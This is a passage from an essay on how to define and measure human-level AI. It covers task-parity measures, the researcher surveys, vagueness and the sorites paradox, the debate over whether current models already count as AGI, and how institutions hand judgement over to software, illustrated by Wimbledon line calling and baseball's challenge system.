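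Mertens and colleagues conclude that progress mostly resembles a "rising tide", in which AI improves steadily across many tasks. They find little evidence of "crashing waves", in which it suddenly masters a narrow group of them. Even steady improvement could make the share of work at parity jump suddenly. Suppose the success rates for all tasks lay between 68% and 72% and rose by eight points a year, which is about the recent pace. Every task would pass 90% within the same six months, and the share would go from zero to 100%. Success rates on real tasks are surely more spread out. The study covers only text-based tasks that a language model can attempt, so it leaves out much of the work that is likely to reach parity last.

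### Uneven ability

AI's ability is uneven, or "jagged", when it is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. In the example above, AI has had 19 years to improve at the first group of tasks by the time it reaches parity on the last, which is why AI Impacts expects the first machine to reach parity on every group to look superhuman.

The reasoning assumes that AI keeps improving at a task after overtaking people, as chess programs did after Deep Blue, and that the task leaves room for improvement. Software that already transcribes a clear recording without mistakes cannot become more accurate, although it can become faster and cheaper. The first system to match people at every task would therefore probably be far better than them at tasks such as chess or mathematics, but only faster and cheaper at tasks such as transcription.

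If this is right, AI would never be roughly as good as people at every task at once. It would be worse than people at a shrinking number of tasks and much better at a growing number, until the last weakness disappeared. The date of full parity would then depend on AI's weakest ability, and we could infer very little from it about the others.

### When tasks depend on one another

Even full parity on a list of tasks can overstate what AI can do, because people combine tasks into jobs. Settling a large claim might take 20 steps, such as checking the policy, requesting documents and calculating the payment, with each step depending on the earlier ones. If software gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To settle 95% of claims correctly, it would need a success rate of about 99.7% at each step. The same calculation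 makes the projection for 2030 less impressive. In a job of 20 such tasks, a success rate of 88% on each would mean finishing the whole job correctly 8% of the time, and 97% would mean 54%.

However, the errors may not be independent. If the software fails at every step on the same few badly documented claims, and on no others, it will still settle 95% of claims correctly. Errors can also be corrected along the way. If the software or a colleague corrects four out of five before the next step, the success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, and about 82% of claims come out right. People make mistakes at individual steps too, and presumably owe much of their reliability to this kind of checking. The insurer would therefore learn more by comparing finished claims than individual steps.

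A list of tasks can also leave out parts of a job, as GDPval leaves out conversations with clients, or include tasks that a machine would not need to do. For example, a claims assessor writes handover notes before going on holiday, but software that handles every claim from start to finish does not need them. AI can therefore reach parity on every listed task and still fail at the job, or replace the worker without reaching parity on some of the tasks.

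### Two scores for breadth

Researchers have also tried to summarise the breadth of AI's abilities without listing all the work in the economy. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels based on performance percentiles. A system is "competent" at a task if it does at least as well as the median adult with the relevant skill, "expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" if it reaches the 99th. To qualify for one of these labels as a general system, it must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots of the time as "emerging", one level below competent.

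Each level sets a different human standard, so the share of work at parity depends on the level, and the share for "expert" can't be larger than the share for "competent". The levels also show how far AI has gone past the median person. But a system can be competent at most tasks and very bad at the rest, and readers can't tell from the label which tasks those are.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from people's mental abilities instead. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten broad abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists developed over decades by studying how people's results on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

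| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The test questions are often easy for people. For example, one memory test is recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation, and one visual test is finding the way through a maze. Evaluators can assess a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time, so two evaluators may arrive at different totals. The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 predate the models of 2026 and are little guide to how those models would perform.

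GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories is the clearest example of uneven ability in the table. Developers often work around this weakness by giving a model all the relevant documents at the start of each conversation. The insurer could do this with a single claim, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the method is expensive and fails on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated context. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think these can make AI look more general than it is. An employer might reply that a workaround is good enough if the work gets done. That reply has some force if the question is who does the work, but less if the question is whether a machine has a human range of abilities.

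A more serious problem is that the total adds up abilities that cannot substitute for one another. A brilliant mathematician who forgot every conversation overnight would be a poor claims manager, and more mathematical talent would not help. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this by comparing intelligence to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total, and accept that other weights could be just as reasonable.

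The choice of weights makes a large difference to the results. The same published scores give very different pictures of the two models under other rules:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the ten abilities, with equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Count only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 60% | 97% |
| Count an ability only if the model has full marks | 0% | 20% |
| Take the weakest ability | 0% | 0% |

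The third rule is the closest to the share of work at parity, because it gives no credit for partial ability. The fourth rule shows no progress in AI between 2023 and 2025, which seems even more misleading than the total.

The score also stops at human level. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proved important new theorems would score no higher in that subject. A model that scored 100% could therefore have abilities far beyond any person's. Even 100% is a demanding standard, because it represents mastery of every tested ability, and many people with a university degree would fall short.

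Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer the total as a forecast of automation. It leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Replacement AI could come before or after AGI as they define it. The insurer could not infer from a score of 57% that AI can do 57% of its work, or even that the AI can do any particular job.

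### When researchers expect parity on everything

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, asking some when machines could do every task (HLMI) and others when machines could do every occupation (FAOL). Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The headline year is when the average curve reaches 50%, so it can differ from the median respondent's answer.

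| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 the one about FAOL. The latest results come from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and excluded those from people they had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at such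 venues. The answers also predate GPT-5 and later developments.

The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 one. The direction of this change is more trustworthy than the exact dates, which depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability of HLMI by certain fixed years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so they weighted the two equally.

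The gap between the two questions is even harder to explain. An occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether respondents really expected people to have AI that does everything better than they do and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". Different people answered the two questions, so no single respondent has to believe this. But the organisers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of researchers should not differ by 69 years about nearly the same event.

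Grace and colleagues consider several explanations besides the possibility that some people wrongly took FAOL to require adoption. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The FAOL question also followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just thought about the hardest case is likely to give a later date.

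Respondents most often answered that request with computer and mathematical occupations, which got 91 mentions, ahead of the sciences with 77. This looks odd now that Anthropic reports, as cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, that Claude wrote over 90% of the code the company merges into its codebase. The respondents may still be right, because writing code is only part of a programmer's job, but their answers don't suggest that they could easily tell which work would be automated last.

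The difference between doing tasks and holding down a job probably explains only a small part of the gap. Respondents who thought of tasks as short steps might reasonably expect occupations to take longer, because long chains of steps require much higher reliability. But in the data from Mertens and colleagues, the failure rate fell by about a quarter in five quarters. At that pace, raising the success rate from 95% to the 99.7% needed for the 20-step claim would take about 13 years. This is a rough extrapolation, but even twice as long would be well short of the 56 years between HLMI and FAOL in the latest survey.

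It seems more likely that respondents did not work out their answers task by task. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The date for HLMI, which covers every task, moved 13 years earlier. A general change of mood after ChatGPT and GPT-4 is a simpler explanation for this difference than a much larger shift in the dates for the hardest tasks, although such a shift is possible. The answers to the 2016 question about FAOL also look like rough guesses. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports median responses of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%.

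The gap is also much smaller at low probabilities. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, a difference of ten years instead of 69. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers, pooling the two questions, and found a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling makes sense if both groups were forecasting the same event and the wording pushed their answers in different directions. If some respondents had a different event in mind, such as the adoption of AI in every occupation, the pooled dates describe neither event.

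## Whether "human level" has a sharp boundary

Survey designers can give human-level AI a definite date by choosing a cut-off, such as over 90% of tasks. Most people who use the term have no cut-off in mind, so it is hard to see why any particular date would be the right one.

Suppose people make 1,000 kinds of judgement, from diagnosing rashes to pricing second-hand pianos. AI takes over one kind each week, as soon as it can make those judgements as well as people do, so the process takes just over 19 years. AI is clearly not at human level at the start, and it clearly is at the end. But it seems absurd that taking over piano pricing could have brought AI to human level, and the same goes for every other kind of judgement.

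### The puzzle of the heap

This is a version of the sorites paradox, whose name comes from the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), an entry last revised in 2025, traces it to Eubulides in the 4th century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so it follows that a million grains do not make a heap either. The argument about AI has the same form:

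1. Before the first week, AI is not at human level.
2. For every number n from 0 to 999, if AI is not at human level after n weeks, it is not at human level after n + 1 weeks.
3. Therefore, AI is not at human level after 1,000 weeks.

The conclusion is unacceptable, because by then AI makes every kind of judgement as well as people do. The argument also works in reverse. If AI is at human level after 1,000 weeks, and taking away one kind of judgement never changes that, then AI was already at human level before it had taken over any kind of judgement.

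The second premise is the obvious one to reject, but in ordinary logic, rejecting it means accepting that AI went from below human level to human level in a single week, even though the only change was who priced the pianos.

The second premise is plausible only if each week's change is small, but some weeks might bring a large one. If AI acquired the ability to learn any new job, as Nilsson hoped his "educable" system would, that week would be a natural milestone and there would be no paradox. The sorites argument therefore raises a problem for milestones only if progress is gradual, which the argument itself cannot show.

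Stipulating a cut-off also avoids the paradox. If human level means over 90% of the 1,000 kinds, AI reaches it in week 901, and the second premise fails there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* objects that this changes the subject. If someone cuts one head off a two-headed man, no investigation can settle whether that counts as decapitation. Declaring that "decapitate" means removing any head would only replace the question with another that sounds the same. A 90% cut-off may be simple and useful in a survey, but the designers' choice of it doesn't show that human level begins there.

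### Three answers and what they imply for a milestone

Epistemicists think that vague terms have sharp boundaries and that we cannot know where they are. According to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, the way people use a term fixes its boundary, but the pattern of use is too complicated for anyone to work out where the boundary lies. Careful judgement doesn't help either. Our knowledge of such cases is inexact, so we can know that AI is at human level only if it would still be there with slightly less ability. Suppose AI reaches human level in week 637. With slightly less ability it would fall short, so anyone who announced human-level AI that week would be right only by luck.

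If epistemicism is correct, human-level AI arrives on a particular date that nobody can ever identify. It would be a strange milestone, because the machines of week 637 need not differ in any important way from those of week 636, and the boundary could move if people began to use the term differently. Many philosophers find it incredible that such loose usage could pick out a single week. An epistemicist may reply that someone who bets against each of the 1,000 weeks in turn is bound to lose one of the bets, even if nobody can tell which. But this assumes that some week is the right one, which the critics doubt.

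Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine, think that usage leaves the boundary unsettled. They hold that the term can reasonably be made precise in many ways, and that a statement is true if it is true on all of them. Suppose the loosest reasonable version of "human level" requires more than half of the 1,000 kinds of judgement, and the strictest requires more than 90%. Then AI is clearly below human level until the end of week 500 and clearly at human level from the end of week 901. For the 400 weeks in between, it is a borderline case, to which the term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.

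The milestone then becomes a period of nearly eight years. Supervaluationists still accept that AI reached human level in some week, because this is true on every version, but they deny that it happened in any particular week, because the versions disagree about which one. Critics find it odd that "some week made the difference" could be true when it is not true of any particular week. The ends of the period are also unclear, because "reasonable" is itself vague. If it is reasonable to require all 1,000 kinds, as the HLMI surveys in effect do, the period lasts almost two years longer.

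Degree theories treat truth as gradual. In the simplest version, "AI is at human level" is 0.3 true after 300 weeks and 0.7 true after 700. This offers an attractive explanation for why the paradox is so persuasive. In a standard logic of degrees, due to Jan Łukasiewicz, when the second part of an "if ... then" statement is less true than the first, the whole statement falls short of full truth by the difference. "AI is not at human level" loses 0.001 of its truth each week, so each step of the argument from one week to the next is 0.999 true. People easily mistake 0.999 for 1, but a thousand such losses add up to the difference between a fully true premise and a completely false conclusion.

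If degree theories are correct, we should ask to what degree AI has reached human level, rather than when. But the numbers are hard to justify. Someone might reasonably think that AI with 300 of the 1,000 kinds is not at human level, rather than at human level to degree 0.3. And if the degree reaches exactly 1 in some week, that looks like another sharp boundary.

| Time | Epistemicism, with the boundary at week 637 | Supervaluationism | Simple degree theory |
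|---|---|---|---|
| After 300 weeks | Not at human level | Not at human level | 0.3 true |
| After 637 weeks | At human level, but nobody can know it | Borderline | 0.637 true |
| After 1,000 weeks | At human level | At human level | Fully true |

None of the three would let anyone identify the milestone in the week it happened, but on all three the end of the process differs from the beginning. A 100-year-old is clearly not a child, even though his childhood didn't end on a single day. Similarly, the lack of a sharp boundary is poor evidence that AI cannot reach human level.

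The paradox also affects recognition. Suppose a panel has to say every week whether AI is at human level. Its members say no at first and must switch at some point, but they cannot justify switching in that week rather than the week before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which people who switch also change their minds about the last few cases before the switch. If so, the panel would say that AI had been at human level for a while, rather than that it had just got there. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* similarly predicts that people will look back on today's models as the first AGI, much as they now regard the ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

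### Disagreement about which abilities count

The sorites argument requires a series in which every stage is slightly further along than the last. Counting the kinds of judgement a system can make provides such a series, but real AI systems are harder to put in order. Suppose one system can make 900 of the 1,000 kinds of judgement but forgets everything overnight, while another can make only 700 but remembers everything. The answer to which is closer to human level depends on how much memory counts, and further tests of the two systems will not settle that.

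This problem is more like ambiguity than vagueness along one scale. People who disagree about whether 700 kinds are enough still agree about what to measure, while people who disagree about whether memory or physical skill matters are measuring different things. The word "child" can mean a young person or someone's offspring of any age. A speaker can clear this up by saying which is meant, but that doesn't settle when a young person stops being a child. "Human level" is both ambiguous and vague. A speaker can say what to measure by specifying "as good as a typical claims assessor at assessing claims", but some borderline cases remain.

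In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that there is no neutral way to weight all the abilities when combining them into one score. They also suspect that the human standard is unprincipled. A standard based on human tasks leaves out human weaknesses, such as the inability to detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi mentally.

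This is a good objection to treating human level as a natural stage in the development of intelligence. It has less force if the question is whether AI can replace people, because then there is a good reason to focus on the tasks people do and leave out abilities the insurer doesn't need, such as detecting electrical fields.

A dispute about whether 700 kinds are enough becomes irrelevant once AI can do 950, but disagreement over which abilities count can last until AI has all of them. That disagreement may never end if one side cares about something other than ability.

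### Driving to the Bay Area

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares the approach to AGI with driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. Travellers argue more about where the Bay Area begins as they get closer, but this doesn't make the destination any less real.

The argument over definitions would grow as AI approached human level, because the same disagreement would cover a larger share of the remaining distance. Suppose two travellers going from New York to San Francisco disagree by 50 miles about where the Bay Area begins. In New York, about 2,900 miles away, their disagreement concerns less than 2% of the trip. At Sacramento, some 90 miles from San Francisco, it concerns more than half of the distance left. Similarly, whether AGI meant doing most human work or all of it hardly mattered in 1970, but it matters a great deal to someone who thinks that AI will do most work in three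 years and all of it in 19.

Irving's comparison is a good reply to anyone who infers from the arguments about definitions that there is nothing to arrive at. It also fits the theories of vagueness, since a traveller in the middle of San Francisco is in the Bay Area by everyone's definition. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask why it wouldn't be obvious when someone had built AGI if it is so momentous. Part of the answer may be that AGI can be momentous even if crossing its boundary isn't. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AGI marks any discontinuity in the properties of AI systems or their effects, and Irving's comparison doesn't refute that.

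The comparison is weaker in other respects. Travellers can agree on a map and disagree only about where the Bay Area begins, but people who disagree about AGI may have different destinations in mind, such as AI that does office work, AI that learns as efficiently as a child, and AI that is conscious. Progress towards one of these need not bring AI much closer to the others, even though they seemed to lie in the same direction from far away. A car also arrives all at once, whereas AI passed human level at chess decades ago and is still below it at other things, so some of its abilities will be far past human level before others reach it. Finally, arguments about definitions are poor evidence that AGI is near, because people also argue about confused ideas that they are nowhere near realising.

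Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, uses a similar image but reaches a less reassuring conclusion. In a 2026 essay, she describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. Pointing at the whole cloud was useful from a distance, but in her view today's systems are inside it. If AI had improved evenly, it might have met most definitions of AGI at about the same time, but its abilities are uneven, so it has met some and falls well short of others. She thinks the term now mainly causes misunderstanding, and would rather talk about particular events, such as the full automation of AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

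Irving and Toner can both be right, because there may be a real destination ahead even if "AGI" has become a bad name for it. But each of Toner's events could also lack a sharp boundary, since AI research, too, consists of many tasks that can be automated one by one. Her proposal removes most of the disagreement about what to measure but only some of the vagueness.

### The argument that AI is already there

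Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in their February 2026 *Nature* Comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They use a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and do not claim that it has a sharp boundary. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" but that we recognise clear cases without one. For example, people clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly lack it. They aim to show that current language models clearly have it too, so they don't need to say when the models reached that level.

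They look for the kind of evidence that would convince us about a person and sort it into three tiers. Erika Johnson summarises the tiers in an article for the University of California.

| Tier | Evidence | Do leading models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert level | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
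| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not required, since few people meet it |

Most people never reach the expert tier, yet we don't doubt their general intelligence. Chen and colleagues argue that it would be unfair to ask more of a machine. No individual knows everything or can do every cognitive task, so they don't require this of AI either. They also argue that AI can be intelligent even though it confidently states falsehoods, since people have false memories. In their view, it doesn't need a body, because Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. Nor does it need to act unprompted, because an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent.

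A gold medal in mathematics or a pass in a licensing exam is weaker evidence of broad competence in a machine than in a human, because neither tests the abilities we take for granted in a human candidate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this point about IQ tests, on which language models can beat the average person without the broad competence such scores suggest in humans. The point also counts against some of the critics, because a ridiculous mistake that would show a person to be incompetent is not enough to show that a machine is.

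Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then reject the demand for bodily skills as biased towards humans. An alien that communicates only by radio may well be intelligent, but it can't do human tasks that involve moving.

Even if Chen and colleagues are right, their conclusion is much weaker than HLMI, because they compare AI with one person, and no one person could do all the work in the economy. The best model of the time scored only 4% on the Remote Labor Index, although no one person could do all those projects either. Chen and colleagues also think that demands for reliability and profit set a commercial standard that has little to do with intelligence. That is a fair point about intelligence, but it doesn't help the insurer decide what to hand over. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considers a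 definition that requires employers to prefer hiring AI over a person for almost any job, and judges that AI clearly did not meet it when Claude Opus 4.6 was current.

### Whether behaviour is enough

Several critics object that no amount of good behaviour could prove that a machine is intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, imagines an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. It would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. The table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin thinks this does not matter, because the example shows that something could in principle behave intelligently without being intelligent. He accepts that we judge other people by their behaviour, but argues that we can do this because we also know that they have human brains and produce the behaviour in much the same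 way as we do.

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, adds that the definition used by Chen and colleagues is circular if "cognitive" tasks just means tasks that require intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, like a definition of gold as a yellow metal, which would include pyrite. For him, intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one to another. He argues that computers can only simulate this, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. He compares them to stage magicians, whose tricks we know are not real magic, however good they are, because we know what kind of methods magicians use.

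If Maudlin and Feser are right, AI could take over all 1,000 kinds of judgement without being intelligent, but it would still be the one making the judgements. Feser's post doesn't identify any job that a lack of intelligence would always prevent a machine from doing. He expects AI to make mistakes over nuances of meaning, but allows that more data may fix them and make the simulation more convincing.

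In *AI and the human mind*, one of the replies *Nature* published, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues are wrong to treat people and language models as two black boxes and compare their outputs. We don't fully know how human minds work, but we do know that developers train language models to predict the next piece of text. He thinks this explains the models' behaviour without any appeal to intelligence, so establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

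This standard seems too strict, since everything a machine does presumably results from its mechanism. It would also cast doubt on human intelligence if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely. And someone can know how developers trained a model without knowing how it reaches an answer. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Comment, told Johnson that there is still no detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

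Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus raise a more practical objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*. They cite a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models tended to remain confident. Likewise, software that agrees with the insurer's assessors on ordinary claims, but for different reasons, may go badly wrong on a new type of car, where an assessor would ask for help. An insurer could test this objection, unlike Feser's, by giving the software unfamiliar claims. The paper describes the models of early 2026, so the weaknesses it lists, such as trouble with long tasks, may not apply to later models.

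Another response is that the question is a bad one. *Turing cycles*, a philosophy blog post about the Comment, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so that the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that no single definition covers everything we call a game. The word works well enough in daily life. But if aliens arrived whose favourite pastime was staring at a rock, it would be pointless to argue whether that was really a game, and better to find new words. This objection seems right about the Comment's title question, but it doesn't apply to more specific ones, such as whether AI estimates car damage as well as an experienced assessor. Those questions have answers even if "intelligence" has no agreed meaning.

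### When it is fair to raise the bar

Believers in AI often complain that sceptics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard says that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people protect their special status by dismissing an ability as merely mechanical once a machine has it. Writing sonnets is a recent example. Turing used it as a sample task in 1950, and language models now do it on demand, but a robotics group maintains in Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026) that something profound is still missing.

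Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite complaint. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that people who announce its arrival have lowered the standard to good benchmark results. Both complaints may be justified, since they are about different people.

Whether changing a test is fair depends on what the old test was for. Researchers had taken chess as a sign of general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it wasn't one, so giving up the test was a correction, just as a doctor should stop relying on a blood test that turns out to be positive in healthy patients. Similarly, some early chatbots passed versions of the Turing test by exploiting gullible judges, which was a good reason to find better judges.

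Raising the bar looks more like evasion when the critic cannot name an ability that the old test was meant to guarantee and the machine still lacks. It is also suspicious if the people the machine is being compared with would fail the new test. Remembering last week's conversation is a fair requirement, because nearly everyone can do it. Béchard jokes that AI is now expected to solve PhD-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make a fortune on the stock market, which would disqualify almost all of humanity. Insisting on revolutionary discoveries is likewise unreasonable if we are comparing AI with an ordinary person, but it is reasonable if we want to know whether AI can do all the work people do, because some people make such discoveries for a living.

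The easiest protection against evasion is to write the standard down in advance and keep to it, as the surveys of AI researchers did by using the same definition of HLMI in 2016 and 2023. Once AI makes all 1,000 kinds of judgement on a fixed list as well as people do, anyone who still denies that it is at human level has to add to the list or appeal to something other than performance. Additions can be fair, because people may have taken up new kinds of work since the list was written. An appeal to understanding or consciousness may also be correct, but it would not give the insurer a reason to take its assessors back.

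## Why replacement lags behind ability

The insurer may know that its software estimates car damage as well as its assessors do and still leave every estimate to the assessors. Hospitals have been in a similar position with some kinds of X-ray for years. How long this delay lasts depends on how serious mistakes are, who is liable for them and what the law allows. Better software only partly changes these factors.

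### From advice to decisions without people

Institutions usually hand over a judgement in stages. The claims department could go through five of them.

| Stage | What the software does | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Gives a second opinion | Makes the estimate |
| Default | Fills in an estimate | Changes it where necessary |
| Sign-off | Prepares the whole decision | Approves or rejects it |
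| Exceptions | Settles ordinary claims | Decides the unusual ones |
| No human | Settles every claim | Nothing |

Cost often drives the move from sign-off to exceptions. Reviewing a claim is worth the money if

L > R / (e × c)

where L is the cost of an average mistake, R is the cost of a review, e is the share of claims in which the software makes a mistake, and c is the share of those mistakes that the reviewer catches. Suppose a review costs $10, the software gets 2% of claims wrong and the assessor catches half of the mistakes. A review then prevents one mistake per hundred claims, so it pays only where a mistake would cost more than $1,000. If a new version of the software gets only 0.5% of claims wrong, the threshold rises to $4,000, and many more claims go through without anyone looking at them. The threshold also rises if assessors become less attentive, because it makes no sense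 to pay for reviews that catch nothing.

Liability has the opposite effect. If courts award higher damages for mistakes in unreviewed decisions, L goes up and more reviews are worth paying for. Customers who distrust the software may appeal more often, which also makes unreviewed decisions more expensive. And if the law requires a licensed assessor to approve every estimate, the department has to stay at sign-off, however good the software is.

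None of these moves looks like the replacement of human judgement. Assessors who leave 98 out of 100 defaults unchanged have already lost most of their influence, but they still have the same job and responsibility. Most of the jobs disappear when the reviews stop, and by then the reviews are changing very little. By the time the last assessor leaves, they are deciding only a few odd claims.

### Line calls at Wimbledon, 2007 to 2025

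Line judging at Wimbledon is a completed case of replacement. From 2007 to 2024, players could challenge a line judge's call with an electronic replay, according to Journal-News' *Wimbledon gets rid of line judges in favor of recorded voices*. The replays came from Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball. In 2023 the ATP, which runs the men's tour, decided to use electronic calls from 2025, as Field Level Media's *Out! Wimbledon replaces line judges with electronic line calling* (2024) reported. Wimbledon tested live electronic calls during its 2024 tournament, announced that October that it would adopt them, and used them on all 18 match courts in 2025. It replaced about 300 line judges and kept around 80 as assistants, who have no say in the calls, according to Armstrong (2025).

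At Wimbledon, Hawk-Eye decided challenged calls from 2007, but line judges still made the first call on every ball until Hawk-Eye took over that job too in 2025. Replacement began in 2007 if it means that human judgement is no longer final, but not until 2025 if it means that people no longer do the work. The organisers presented the later change as a continuation, saying that it "builds on the existing ball-tracking and line-calling technology", according to Associated Press' *Wimbledon tennis tournament replaces line judges with AI technology* (2024).

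Even so, replacement is unlikely ever to have a much clearer date than 2025. Line calling is a single kind of judgement, each call has a correct answer, one organisation controls all the courts, and anyone watching could see that the line judges had gone.

The organisers considered the technology "sufficiently robust" after the 2024 tests, but players including Emma Raducanu and Jack Draper questioned its accuracy. In a fourth-round match, Hawk-Eye failed to register that a ball had landed out, and Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova had to replay a point she had clearly won. She told the umpire "they stole the game from me".

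Other objections had nothing to do with accuracy. Idman.biz's *Wimbledon says goodbye to line judges after 148 years* (2025) reports that Pauline Eyre, who had judged lines at Wimbledon 16 times, told CNN that the sport is "about people" and worried that the change would discourage young officials. In an essay Armstrong posted, Feng Li, a professor of information management, argues that people want decisions they can understand and appeal against, not just correct ones. Wimbledon seemed to offer no formal way to challenge Hawk-Eye during a match. But Aryna Sabalenka, then ranked first in the world, liked the new system because she no longer had to wonder whether to challenge a call.

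The umpire still announces the score and penalises players for taking too long. Frances Tiafoe complained that the official had almost nothing else to do. Line judges also used to report obscenities and spitting at their end of the court, according to The Irish Times (2025). Hawk-Eye doesn't report such behaviour, so Wimbledon removed the line judges without automating all of their work.

### Why baseball still has umpires

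In 2026, Major League Baseball introduced a system similar to Wimbledon's earlier one. The umpire behind the plate still calls balls and strikes, but a batter, pitcher or catcher who disagrees can appeal to cameras that track each pitch. A team can keep challenging until it has been wrong twice (ESPN, *2026 MLB ABS challenge system tracker*, 2026).

Players made 10,557 challenges in the first season, and the cameras overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Players challenge only the calls they think are mistaken, so 54% is not the umpires' error rate across all calls. In the first three weeks, players challenged 2.6% of ball and strike calls, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. If 54% of those challenges succeeded, the cameras changed about 1.4% of ball and strike calls.

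Since the cameras track every pitch, the league could presumably use them for every call, but a wrong call stands if nobody challenges it or the team has run out of challenges. This limit seems to be part of the appeal. The Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026) compares the challenges to a poker hand and describes the system as instantly popular with fans. Players are selective early in the game, when 61% of challenges succeed. They are much less selective in the ninth inning, when only 40% succeed, because there may be no later innings to save challenges for.

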